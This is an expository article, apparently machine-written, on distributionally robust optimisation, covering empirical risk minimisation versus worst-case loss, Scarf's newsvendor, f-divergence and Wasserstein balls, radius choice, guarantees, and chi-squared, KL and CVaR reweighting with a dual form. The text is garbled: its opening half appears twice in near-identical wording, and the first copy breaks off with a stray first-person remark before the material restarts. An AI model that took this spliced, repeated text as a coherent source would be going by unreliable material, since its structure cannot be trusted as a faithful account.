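# Distributionally robust optimisation: minimising the worst-case loss over distributions near the training data

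## Average loss and worst-case loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making another decision, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. DRO minimises the worst-case loss, which is the model's highest average loss under any distribution in a chosen set, usually those within some distance of the training data. The method started in operations research, with problems such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Statisticians and machine learning researchers later adopted it, mostly for models that have to work on rare kinds of input or on data that differ from their training data.

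### What an average leaves out

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta; x)$ for its loss on an example $x$, a number that is higher the worse the model does (in regression, say, the squared error of its prediction). If examples come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; X)]$ is the average of the loss over $P$. The natural target is the expected loss under $P_0$, the distribution that produced the data. But nobody knows $P_0$. What one has is a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the usual move is to put the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_n$, which gives probability $1/n$ to each training example, in the place of $P_0$:

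$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i).$$

Minimising the average loss over the training data is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Operations researchers call it sample average approximation, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

A model's average loss can be low even when its loss on some examples is very high. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 950 easy and 50 hard, and there are three candidate models. Each model's loss does not vary among the easy examples or among the hard ones.

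| Model | Loss on an easy example | Loss on a hard example | Average loss (5% hard) | Average loss if 20% were hard | Highest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ERM picks A because its average loss is 0.025 lower than B's, even though its loss on the 50 hard examples is more than three times as high. If those examples come from one group of people, the model performs badly for that group, but the average loss barely reflects it. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) pointed to speech recognisers that did badly on minority accents, and to face recognition, video captioning and language identification systems whose performance varied with race, gender or age.

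### The worst case as a game

DRO replaces the average in ERM with a worst case. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be a set of distributions, the ambiguity set. The problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)].$$

The inner supremum is the worst-case risk of $\theta$. It is the highest expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{B}$, or the least upper bound on the expected losses if no distribution attains that bound.

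The formula can be read as a game in which the modeller chooses $\theta$, and then an opponent who has seen the model picks the distribution $Q$ from $\mathcal{B}$ that gives it the highest expected loss. Suppose $\mathcal{B}$ is a ball around the training data in an f-divergence (a measure of how far one distribution's probabilities depart from another's). Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the opponent's move in this case as re-weighting the samples, with a limit on how far the weights can depart from equal. The opponent replaces the equal weights $1/n$ with weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to 1, and the modeller's loss becomes $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i)$.

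Suppose the budget in the invented case lets the opponent raise the share of hard examples from 5% to at most 20%. The opponent takes the full 20% against either model, which gives a loss of 0.48 for A and 0.28 for B, so DRO picks B. Compared with A, the model ERM picks, B has an average loss 0.025 higher and a worst-case loss 0.20 lower. The opponent finds the hard examples by their loss, so against a model with different weak points it would put the weight elsewhere. This makes DRO different from deciding in advance to count certain examples more heavily.

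The order of the moves also separates DRO from classical robust statistics, as Blanchet and colleagues point out. In robust statistics, some of the data are already corrupt when the statistician sees them, so a sensible estimator can be optimistic and discount the points that look wrong. In DRO, the distribution changes after the decision, so the estimator has to be pessimistic. Robust statistics therefore gives less weight to a point with a very high loss, while DRO gives it more, which is a real problem for DRO if the point is a mistake in the data.

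### From Scarf's newsvendor to balls around data

All of this leaves open which distributions belong in $\mathcal{B}$. Herbert Scarf worked on a version of the question in 1958, and Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in their own review titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call him "arguably the first" to take this approach. His newsvendor must order stock before seeing demand, and knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set holds every demand distribution with those two values, and he solved for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit. With selling price $p$, unit cost $c$ and worthless leftovers, the answer is

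$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right),$$

unless the margin is so thin that ordering nothing is better. For a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a price of 5, the newsvendor orders 115 units if they cost 1 each and 85 if they cost 4. Critics have called the model too conservative, because the distribution that attains the worst case is an odd one that puts all its probability on a few points. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that Scarf's quantity is also optimal for a heavy-tailed demand distribution (a censored Student's t with parameter 2). I.e. an implausible worst case can still lead to a reasonable decision.

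For decades most work used sets of this type, which fix or bound a few moments such as the mean and the variance. In 2010 Delage and Ye let the moments vary within bounds estimated from data, and Rahimian and Mehrotra trace the spread of the name "distributionally robust optimisation" to them. But very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. As Blanchet and colleagues explain, a moment set still includes distributions far from the truth even when the sample is huge and the bounds on the moments are almost tight, so more data doesn't remove the conservatism unless the best decision depends only on means and variances. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal, den Hertog, De Waegenaere, Melenberg and Rennen in 2013, and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, with the alternative that most of machine learning now uses. This alternative is to take a reference distribution, typically $\hat{P}_n$,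 and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all distributions within a radius $\rho$ of it. The distance can be an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move. Either way, one can tune the radius and shrink the set onto the data.

### Two reasons for a radius

At $\rho = 0$ the ball contains only $\hat{P}_n$, so DRO is ERM. When the radius is large enough for the opponent to put all the weight on one example, the worst-case risk over a divergence ball around the training data is the highest single training loss. DRO then picks C in the table, with an average loss of 0.50, although 0.195 was available. Kuhn and colleagues show more generally that if the set contains every distribution on a given range of outcomes, DRO becomes plain robust optimisation, which guards against the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is. The useful radii lie between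 these extremes, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the ball.

One purpose is to guard against sampling error. The model will be used on data from the same $P_0$ that produced the sample, but $\hat{P}_n$ is only an estimate of $P_0$, and minimising the training loss favours models that benefit from the estimate's errors. Averaged over possible samples, the lowest training loss is never higher than the lowest true expected loss, and it is usually lower because the model is chosen partly for its fit to chance features of the sample. Kuhn and colleagues note that this effect is called overfitting in machine learning, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, and error maximisation in finance. The ball should shrink as data accumulate, since $\hat{P}_n$ approaches $P_0$. For f-divergences, Duchi and Namkoong give the appropriate radius as a constant divided by $n$.

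The other purpose is to guard against distribution shift, where the data the model is used on come from some $Q$ that differs from $P_0$. A larger sample from $P_0$ brings $\hat{P}_n$ closer to $P_0$ but does not narrow the gap between $P_0$ and $Q$. The radius therefore stays fixed as $n$ grows, and it must be large enough to include $Q$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) explains this requirement when comparing DRO with robust satisficing, which needs no preset radius.

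These two prescriptions can lead to different models on the same data. In the invented case, if distance is measured by the χ² divergence (the f-divergence with $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$), letting the hard share reach 20% requires a radius of about 0.24. A radius for sampling error, with the constant set at 2 for illustration, is $2/1000 = 0.002$, which lets the hard share rise only from 5% to about 6.4%. At that share, model A still has the lower loss, roughly 0.221 compared with 0.226 for B. So DRO chooses the same model as ERM here with the radius for sampling error, but a different one with the radius for a substantial shift.

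Either kind of radius can be the wrong choice. With a radius of $2/n$ and 100,000 examples in the same proportions, the opponent can move the hard share only to about 5.1%, so whatever protection against shift there was at small $n$ has nearly vanished. If the radius is instead fixed at 0.24 and there is no shift, DRO still returns B and gives up the 0.025 however much data there is, even once $\hat{P}_n$ has all but converged to $P_0$.

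Kuhn and colleagues summarise a 2023 result by Blanchet and Shapiro that makes the boundary between these cases more precise by identifying a critical rate for shrinking the radius. If the radius shrinks faster, the ball's effect is negligible next to the sampling error and DRO behaves like ERM. At the critical rate, the ball acts as a regulariser (an added penalty) of about the same size as the sampling noise. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball dominates the noise. The survey gives the critical rate as $n^{-1/2}$. For a smooth divergence such as χ², the ball's effect on the loss grows with the square root of the radius, so the matching rate for the radius is $1/n$, the same as Duchi and Namkoong's.

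### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee of DRO is short. For any model $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)] \;\le\; \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(\theta; X)] \qquad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{B}.$$

This follows from the definition of a supremum and holds for a model from any source, including ERM. Model A also has a guarantee, with a bound of 0.48. Minimising over $\theta$ gives the lowest such bound among the available models. The guarantee's usefulness then depends on whether the distribution of interest is in $\mathcal{B}$. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), which uses Wasserstein balls, states that DRO is based on the assumption that it is.

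For sampling error, probability theory can sometimes justify the assumption. Kuhn and colleagues give a theorem that if the ball contains $P_0$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ over the draw of the sample, then with at least that probability the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true expected loss for all models at once, however complex the model class. However, a χ² or KL ball around $\hat{P}_n$ (KL divergence is another f-divergence) contains only re-weightings of the training examples. A continuous $P_0$ gives those examples total probability zero, so it lies outside the ball at every finite radius. For divergence balls, Kuhn and colleagues therefore restrict this approach to discrete distributions, and if the divergence is χ² or KL, every possible value must also have appeared in the sample.

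I think that is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition and other arguments avoid it.

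## Average loss and worst-case loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model or other decision when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. DRO minimises the highest average loss across a set of distributions, usually those within some distance of the training data. It started in operations research, with problems such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. Statisticians and machine learning researchers later adopted it, mostly for models that have to work on rare kinds of input or on data that differ from their training data.

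### What an average leaves out

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\theta; x)$ for its loss on an example $x$, a number that is higher the worse the model does (in regression, say, the squared error of its prediction). If examples come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; X)]$ is the average of the loss over $P$. The natural target is the expected loss under $P_0$, the distribution that produced the data. But nobody knows $P_0$. What one has is a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the usual move is to put the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_n$, which gives probability $1/n$ to each training example, in the place of $P_0$:

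$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which operations researchers call sample average approximation (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*).

The average loss can be low even when some individual losses are very high. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 950 easy and 50 hard, and there are three candidate models, each with a loss that does not vary within either group.

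| Model | Loss on an easy example | Loss on a hard example | Average loss (5% hard) | Average loss if 20% were hard | Highest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 0.48 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ERM picks A because its average loss is 0.025 lower than B's, but A's loss on the 50 hard examples is more than three times as high. If those examples come from one group of people, the model works badly for that group while the average still looks good. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, pointed to speech recognisers that did badly on minority accents, and to face recognition, video captioning and language identification systems whose performance varied with race, gender or age.

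### The worst case as a game

DRO replaces the average in ERM with a worst case. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be a set of distributions, the ambiguity set. The problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)].$$

The supremum is the highest expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal{B}$, or the least upper bound if no distribution attains it. This supremum is the worst-case risk of $\theta$.

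One can read the formula as a game in which the modeller chooses $\theta$ and an opponent, having seen that choice, picks the distribution $Q$ from $\mathcal{B}$ that gives the highest expected loss. When $\mathcal{B}$ is a ball around the training data in an f-divergence (a measure of how far one distribution's probabilities depart from another's), the opponent re-weights the samples, as Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. The opponent replaces the equal weights $1/n$ with weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to 1 and stay within a set divergence of the equal weights. The modeller's loss is then $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i)$.

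Suppose the budget in the invented case lets the opponent raise the share of hard examples from 5% to at most 20%. The opponent takes the full 20% against either model, which gives a loss of 0.48 for A and 0.28 for B. DRO therefore picks B, which has an average loss 0.025 higher than A, the ERM choice, but a worst-case loss 0.20 lower. DRO differs from deciding in advance to count certain examples more heavily, because the opponent finds the hard examples by their loss and would put the weight elsewhere against a model with different weak points.

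The order of the moves also separates DRO from classical robust statistics, which behaves in nearly the opposite way despite the similar name. Blanchet and colleagues explain that in robust statistics some of the data are already corrupt when the statistician sees them, so an estimator can be optimistic and discount points that look wrong. In DRO the distribution changes after the decision, so the estimator has to be pessimistic. A point with a very high loss therefore tends to lose weight in robust statistics and gain weight in DRO, which is a problem for DRO if the point is a mistake in the data.

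### From Scarf's newsvendor to balls around data

All of this leaves open which distributions belong in $\mathcal{B}$. Herbert Scarf worked on a version of the question in 1958, and Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call him "arguably the first" to take this approach. His newsvendor must order stock before seeing demand, and knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set holds every demand distribution with those two values, and he solved for the order with the highest worst-case expected profit. With selling price $p$, unit cost $c$ and worthless leftovers, the answer is

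$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right),$$

unless the margin is so thin that ordering nothing is better. For a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a price of 5, the newsvendor orders 115 units if they cost 1 each and 85 if they cost 4. Critics have called the model too conservative, because the distribution that attains the worst case is an odd one that puts all its probability on a few points. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) reply that the order quantity is what matters in practice, and that Scarf's quantity is also optimal for a heavy-tailed demand distribution (a censored Student's t with parameter 2). So an implausible worst case can still lead to a reasonable decision.

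Early work mostly used sets of this type, which fix or bound a few moments such as the mean and the variance. In 2010 Delage and Ye let the moments themselves vary within bounds estimated from data, and Rahimian and Mehrotra credit them with popularising the name "distributionally robust optimisation". Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. As Blanchet and colleagues explain, a moment set therefore still includes distributions far from the truth even when the sample is huge and the bounds on the moments are almost tight, so more data doesn't remove the conservatism unless the best decision depends only on means and variances.

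Most of the later literature uses an alternative that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Ben-Tal, den Hertog, De Waegenaere, Melenberg and Rennen in 2013, and to Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016. It takes a reference distribution, typically $\hat{P}_n$, and lets $\mathcal{B}$ contain every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of it. The distance can be an f-divergence or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move. Either way, one can tune the size of $\mathcal{B}$ by changing $\rho$, and the set shrinks to the reference distribution as $\rho$ goes to zero.

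### Two reasons for a radius

At $\rho = 0$ the ball contains only $\hat{P}_n$, so DRO is the same as ERM. If a divergence ball around the training data is large enough, the opponent can put all the weight on one example. The worst-case risk is then the highest single training loss, and DRO picks C in the table, with an average loss of 0.50, even though 0.195 was available. Kuhn and colleagues make the point more generally: if the set contains every distribution on a given range of outcomes, DRO becomes plain robust optimisation, which guards against the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is. The useful radii lie between these extremes, and the right one depends on what the ball is for.

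One purpose is to guard against sampling error. The model will be used on data from the same $P_0$ that produced the sample, but $\hat{P}_n$ is only an estimate of $P_0$, and minimising over an estimate favours models whose losses look low because of its errors. Averaged over possible samples, the lowest training loss is never higher than the lowest true expected loss, and is usually lower. Kuhn and colleagues list different fields' names for this effect: overfitting in machine learning, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, and error maximisation in finance. The ball should shrink as data accumulate, because $\hat{P}_n$ approaches $P_0$. For f-divergences, Duchi and Namkoong give the appropriate radius as a constant divided by $n$.

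The other purpose is to guard against distribution shift, where the data encountered in use come from some $Q$ that differs from $P_0$. A larger sample from $P_0$ brings $\hat{P}_n$ closer to $P_0$ but does not reduce the gap between $P_0$ and $Q$. The radius therefore stays fixed as $n$ grows, and it must be large enough to reach $Q$. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) explains this requirement in comparing DRO with an alternative framework that needs no preset radius.

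These prescriptions can lead to different models on the same data. In the invented case, if distance is measured by the χ² divergence (the f-divergence with $f(t) = (t-1)^2/2$), letting the hard share reach 20% takes a radius of about 0.24. A radius for sampling error, with the constant set at 2 for illustration, is $2/1000 = 0.002$, which lets the hard share rise only from 5% to about 6.4%. At 6.4%, model A still has a lower loss than B, roughly 0.221 against 0.226. DRO therefore chooses the same model as ERM when the radius is set for sampling error, but a different one when it is set for a substantial shift.

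The wrong kind of radius can give too little protection against shift or raise average loss unnecessarily. With a radius of $2/n$ and 100,000 examples in the same proportions, the opponent can move the hard share only to about 5.1%, so any protection against shift at small $n$ has nearly vanished. With a fixed radius of 0.24 and no shift, DRO still returns B and gives up the 0.025 in average loss, even with unlimited data, when $\hat{P}_n$ has all but converged to $P_0$.

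Kuhn and colleagues summarise a 2023 result by Blanchet and Shapiro that makes the boundary between these cases more precise by identifying a critical rate at which the radius shrinks. If the radius shrinks faster than that, the ball's effect is negligible next to the sampling error and DRO behaves like ERM. At the critical rate, the ball acts as a regulariser (an added penalty) of about the same size as the sampling noise. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball has more effect than the noise. The critical rate in the survey is $n^{-1/2}$. For a smooth divergence such as χ², the ball's effect on the loss grows with the square root of the radius, so the matching rate for the radius is $1/n$, in line with Duchi and Namkoong.

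### What the guarantee covers

The basic guarantee of DRO is short. For any model $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X)] \;\le\; \sup_{Q' \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(\theta; X)] \qquad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{B}.$$

This guarantee follows from the definition of a supremum and holds for any model, including one trained by ERM. Model A also has a guarantee, with a bound of 0.48. Minimising over $\theta$ gives the lowest such bound that the available models allow. The guarantee's usefulness then depends on whether the distribution one cares about is in $\mathcal{B}$. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026), which uses Wasserstein balls, explicitly states that DRO is based on the assumption that it is.

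For sampling error, probability theory can sometimes justify the assumption. Kuhn and colleagues give a theorem that if the ball contains $P_0$ with probability at least $1 - \eta$ over the draw of the sample, then with at least that probability the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true expected loss for all models at once. This holds regardless of the complexity of the model class. However, a χ² or KL ball around $\hat{P}_n$ (KL divergence is another f-divergence) contains only re-weightings of the training examples. If $P_0$ is continuous, the training examples have total probability zero under it, so $P_0$ lies outside the ball at every finite radius. For these balls, the theorem is therefore useful only if $P_0$ is discrete and every possible value has appeared in the sample.

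A guarantee is still possible when the ball doesn't contain $P_0$, because containing it is sufficient but not necessary. Duchi and Namkoong use the worst-case risk around $\hat{P}_n$ to estimate the worst-case risk around $P_0$, which bounds the risk under every $Q$ within $\rho$ of $P_0$. The error in this estimate shrinks as $n$ grows. For small radii, one can also aim for a confidence bound on the expected loss itself, which doesn't require the ball to contain $P_0$. Wasserstein balls can contain $P_0$ because they include distributions that place probability away from the training examples.

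No theorem of this kind is available for distribution shift. A sample from $P_0$ can't show whether the future distribution will lie within $\rho$ of $P_0$, so that has to be a judgement. If the judgement is wrong, the bound no longer applies. Model B has a bound of 0.28 for hard shares up to 20%, but at a share of 40% its loss is 0.36. That is still far better than A's 0.86, but the bound did not guarantee it.

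Even for distributions inside the set, the guarantee only bounds a model's loss and doesn't compare it with ERM's. Duchi and Namkoong say that their formulation does not by itself guarantee better performance than ERM for shifts other than the worst case. In the invented case, B has a lower loss than A only once the hard share passes about 6.7%. If the share rises from 5% to 6%, a shift in the direction DRO is designed for, B's loss is 0.224 and A's is 0.214.

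## How a divergence ball reweights the training examples

In the three-model example, every training example was either easy or hard, and the opponent put all the extra weight on the hard ones. Real losses take many values, so the opponent has to decide how much weight each example gets, and the answer depends on which divergence defines the ball. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of a fixed model $\theta$ on training example $i$. We can work through the reweighting by hand using five examples with losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have mean 2 and variance 2.

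### f-divergences and the Cressie-Read family

An f-divergence starts from a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and $f(t) = \infty$ for negative $t$. If the opponent changes the weight of example $i$ from $1/n$ to $q_i$, the ratio of new weight to old is $nq_i$. The divergence is the average of $f$ over these ratios:

$$D_f(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(nq_i).$$

Equal weights have a divergence of zero, and the ball of radius $\rho$ contains all weights with $D_f(q) \le \rho$.

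This formula assumes that the opponent puts probability only on the training examples. A distribution that puts probability anywhere else has an infinite ratio there, because $\hat{P}_n$ assigns zero probability there. Kuhn and colleagues show that the divergence is then infinite whenever $f(t)$ grows faster than linearly, as it does for χ² and KL, so χ² and KL balls contain only reweightings of the training examples.

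Total variation distance, by contrast, uses $f(t) = |t-1|/2$, which grows only linearly, and a ball of radius 0.2 lets the opponent move a fifth of the probability anywhere. In the five-loss example, the opponent takes that fifth from the example with loss 0. If it must stay within the sample, it moves the fifth to the example with loss 4, and the average loss rises to 2.8. If some input outside the sample has a loss of 10, the average can rise to 4. Many papers rule out moving probability to unseen inputs by requiring the distribution to stay on the sample, a restriction that Kuhn and colleagues trace to Ben-Tal and coauthors in 2013.

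Most of the divergences in use belong to the Cressie-Read family, which has a single exponent $k$:

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Setting $k = 2$ gives $(t-1)^2/2$, the χ² divergence. As $k$ approaches 1, $f_k$ approaches $t \log t - t + 1$, which gives KL. As $k$ approaches 0, it approaches $-\log t + t - 1$, which gives KL with the two distributions swapped. Every $f_k$ has the same curvature at $t = 1$, so a slight reweighting has nearly the same divergence under all of them. This is also why small balls of every kind lead to the same penalty on the variance of the loss. Kuhn and colleagues define χ² without the factor 1/2, so a ball of radius 0.25 in the convention here has radius 0.5 in theirs.

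### The worst weights

The opponent maximises $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ over non-negative weights that sum to 1 and satisfy $D_f(q) \le \rho$. This is a convex problem, so Lagrange multipliers solve it. Give the radius constraint a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, give the constraint on the sum a multiplier $\eta$, and form

$$L(q, \lambda, \eta) = \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(nq_i) - \rho\Big) - \eta\Big(\sum_i q_i - 1\Big).$$

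At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each positive weight is zero, which gives

$$f'(nq_i) = \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the divergence that a little more weight on example $i$ costs. The right side is the distance of the example's loss above $\eta$, in units of $\lambda$. In the Cressie-Read family $f'(1) = 0$, so an example whose loss is exactly $\eta$ keeps its weight of $1/n$. Examples with higher losses gain weight and examples with lower losses lose it. For $k > 1$, solving for the weights gives

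$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + (k-1)\,\frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}\Big)_+^{1/(k-1)},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces a negative number with zero.

For χ² the exponent is 1, so the weight is linear in the loss, cut off at zero. If no weight has to be cut off, $\eta$ is the mean loss and $\lambda = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\rho)}$. In the example, $\rho = 0.25$ gives $\eta = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$, and the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios $nq_i$ are then 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and half their average squared distance from 1 is 0.25, which equals $\rho$. The worst-case risk is $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3$.

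A radius of 0.25 is also the largest at which the straight line gives none of these examples a negative weight, so the cut-off isn't needed. At $\rho = 0.5$ the line would give the first example a negative weight. The opponent instead drops the examples with losses 0 and 1 and puts about 0.15, 0.33 and 0.52 on the other three, for a worst-case risk of about 3.37. At $\rho = 2$ the opponent puts all the weight on the example with loss 4, and a larger radius changes nothing.

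For KL, the limit $k \to 1$ turns the straight line into an exponential:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and at any positive temperature every training example keeps some weight. At $\lambda = 2$, the weights in the example are about 0.06, 0.10, 0.16, 0.26 and 0.43, and the weighted average loss is about 2.91.

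The temperature has no closed formula in terms of the radius, but *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) derives an equation that links them. Let $\Lambda(s) = \log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{s\ell_i}\big)$ with $s = 1/\lambda$. The worst-case risk is the slope $\Lambda'(s)$, and the radius is $s\Lambda'(s) - \Lambda(s)$. The paper uses the lowest expected profit, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. A temperature of 2 corresponds to a radius of about 0.215. For a radius of 0.25, the temperature falls to about 1.83 and the worst-case risk rises to about 2.97.

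Exponential weights also solve the reverse problem of finding the smallest KL divergence at which the average loss reaches a given value. A proof in *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) relies on the classical result that, among distributions with a required mean, an exponential tilt of the reference distribution has the smallest KL divergence from it. In the example, the opponent needs a KL divergence of at least about 0.215 to reach an average loss of 2.91.

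CVaR at level $\alpha$ comes from setting $f$ to zero for ratios between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and to infinity above that, so reweighting carries no penalty until a ratio exceeds the cap. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the ambiguity set as all weights with $q_i \le 1/(\alpha n)$. The opponent gives the example with the highest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the weights sum to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$ the cap on each weight is 0.5, so the examples with losses 3 and 4 get half the weight each and CVaR is 3.5. If $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last example to receive weight gets the remainder. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the example with loss 4 gets two thirds, the example with loss 3 gets one third, and CVaR is about 3.67.

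| Ambiguity set | Weight at loss 0 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only (ERM) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| KL, radius about 0.215 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 2.91 |
| χ², radius 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |

CVaR's higher number doesn't mean it is a harsher criterion in general, because its weights have a χ² divergence of 0.75 from equal weights, three times the radius in the χ² row. A χ² ball of radius 0.75 has a worst-case risk of about 3.58.

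### The dual form

Training this way would require finding $n$ weights for every candidate model, but the multipliers offer a way to avoid that. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, any $\eta$ and any weights inside the ball, the $\lambda$ term in $L$ is non-negative and the $\eta$ term is zero, so $L$ is at least as large as the average loss. Maximising $L$ over all non-negative $q$, without the other constraints, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

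That maximisation splits into one small problem per example, and all of them have the form $f^*(s) = \sup_t\{st - f(t)\}$. The function $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Choosing the $\lambda$ and $\eta$ that make the bound as low as possible gives the dual form:

$$\sup_{q:\,D_f(q)\le\rho}\sum_i q_i\ell_i = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \eta + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

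Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for distributions that put weight only on the training examples, the two sides are equal if $\rho$ is positive and $f$ is continuous at 1. For χ² the conjugate is $f^*(s) = \frac{1}{2}\big((s+1)_+^2 - 1\big)$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 2$, the average of $f^*$ over the five examples is 0.25, so the right side is $0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3$, the same value the weights give.

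The search for the worst distribution is now a minimisation over two numbers, which we can carry out together with the minimisation over $\theta$. Duchi and Namkoong point out that if the loss is convex in $\theta$, the combined problem is jointly convex in all the variables.

For Cressie-Read divergences with $k > 1$, a little algebra removes $\lambda$ as well. Take χ² and let $\tau = \eta - \lambda$, which is the loss at which the straight line of weights reaches zero. Write $M$ for the average of $(\ell_i - \tau)_+^2$. The expression inside the infimum becomes

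$$\tau + \lambda\big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \rho\big) + \frac{M}{2\lambda}.$$

The best $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{M/(1+2\rho)}$, and substituting it leaves a problem in $\tau$ alone:

$$\inf_\tau\Big\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\;\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\tau)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} + \tau\Big\}.$$

In the example, the best threshold is $\tau = 0$. The average squared loss is 6, so the value is $\sqrt{1.5}\times\sqrt{6} = 3$. Papers often write $\eta$ for both the multiplier and the threshold, although the two differ. An example whose loss equals $\eta = 2$ keeps its original weight, while one whose loss equals $\tau = 0$ gets zero weight.

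Duchi and Namkoong give the version for every $k > 1$. With $k_* = k/(k-1)$ and $c_k(\rho) = (1 + k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$, the worst-case risk is

$$\inf_\tau\Big\{c_k(\rho)\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\tau)_+^{k_*}\Big)^{1/k_*} + \tau\Big\}.$$

CVaR has the same form, with $k_* = 1$ and $1/\alpha$ in place of $c_k(\rho)$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, any threshold between 2 and 3 gives 3.5. CVaR is the limit of the family as $k$ goes to infinity, but only if the radius grows with $k$ so that the multiplier stays at $1/\alpha$. If the radius is fixed, the multiplier falls to 1 and the formula gives the ordinary mean.

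In this view, DRO penalises losses above a threshold. χ² penalises the squares of the excesses, and CVaR penalises the excesses themselves. Reducing a loss that is already below the threshold does not lower the worst-case risk. Suppose the loss of 0 fell to −5 (a loss based on a log-density can be negative). The mean would drop from 2 to 1, but the worst-case risk at a χ² radius of 0.25 would remain 3.

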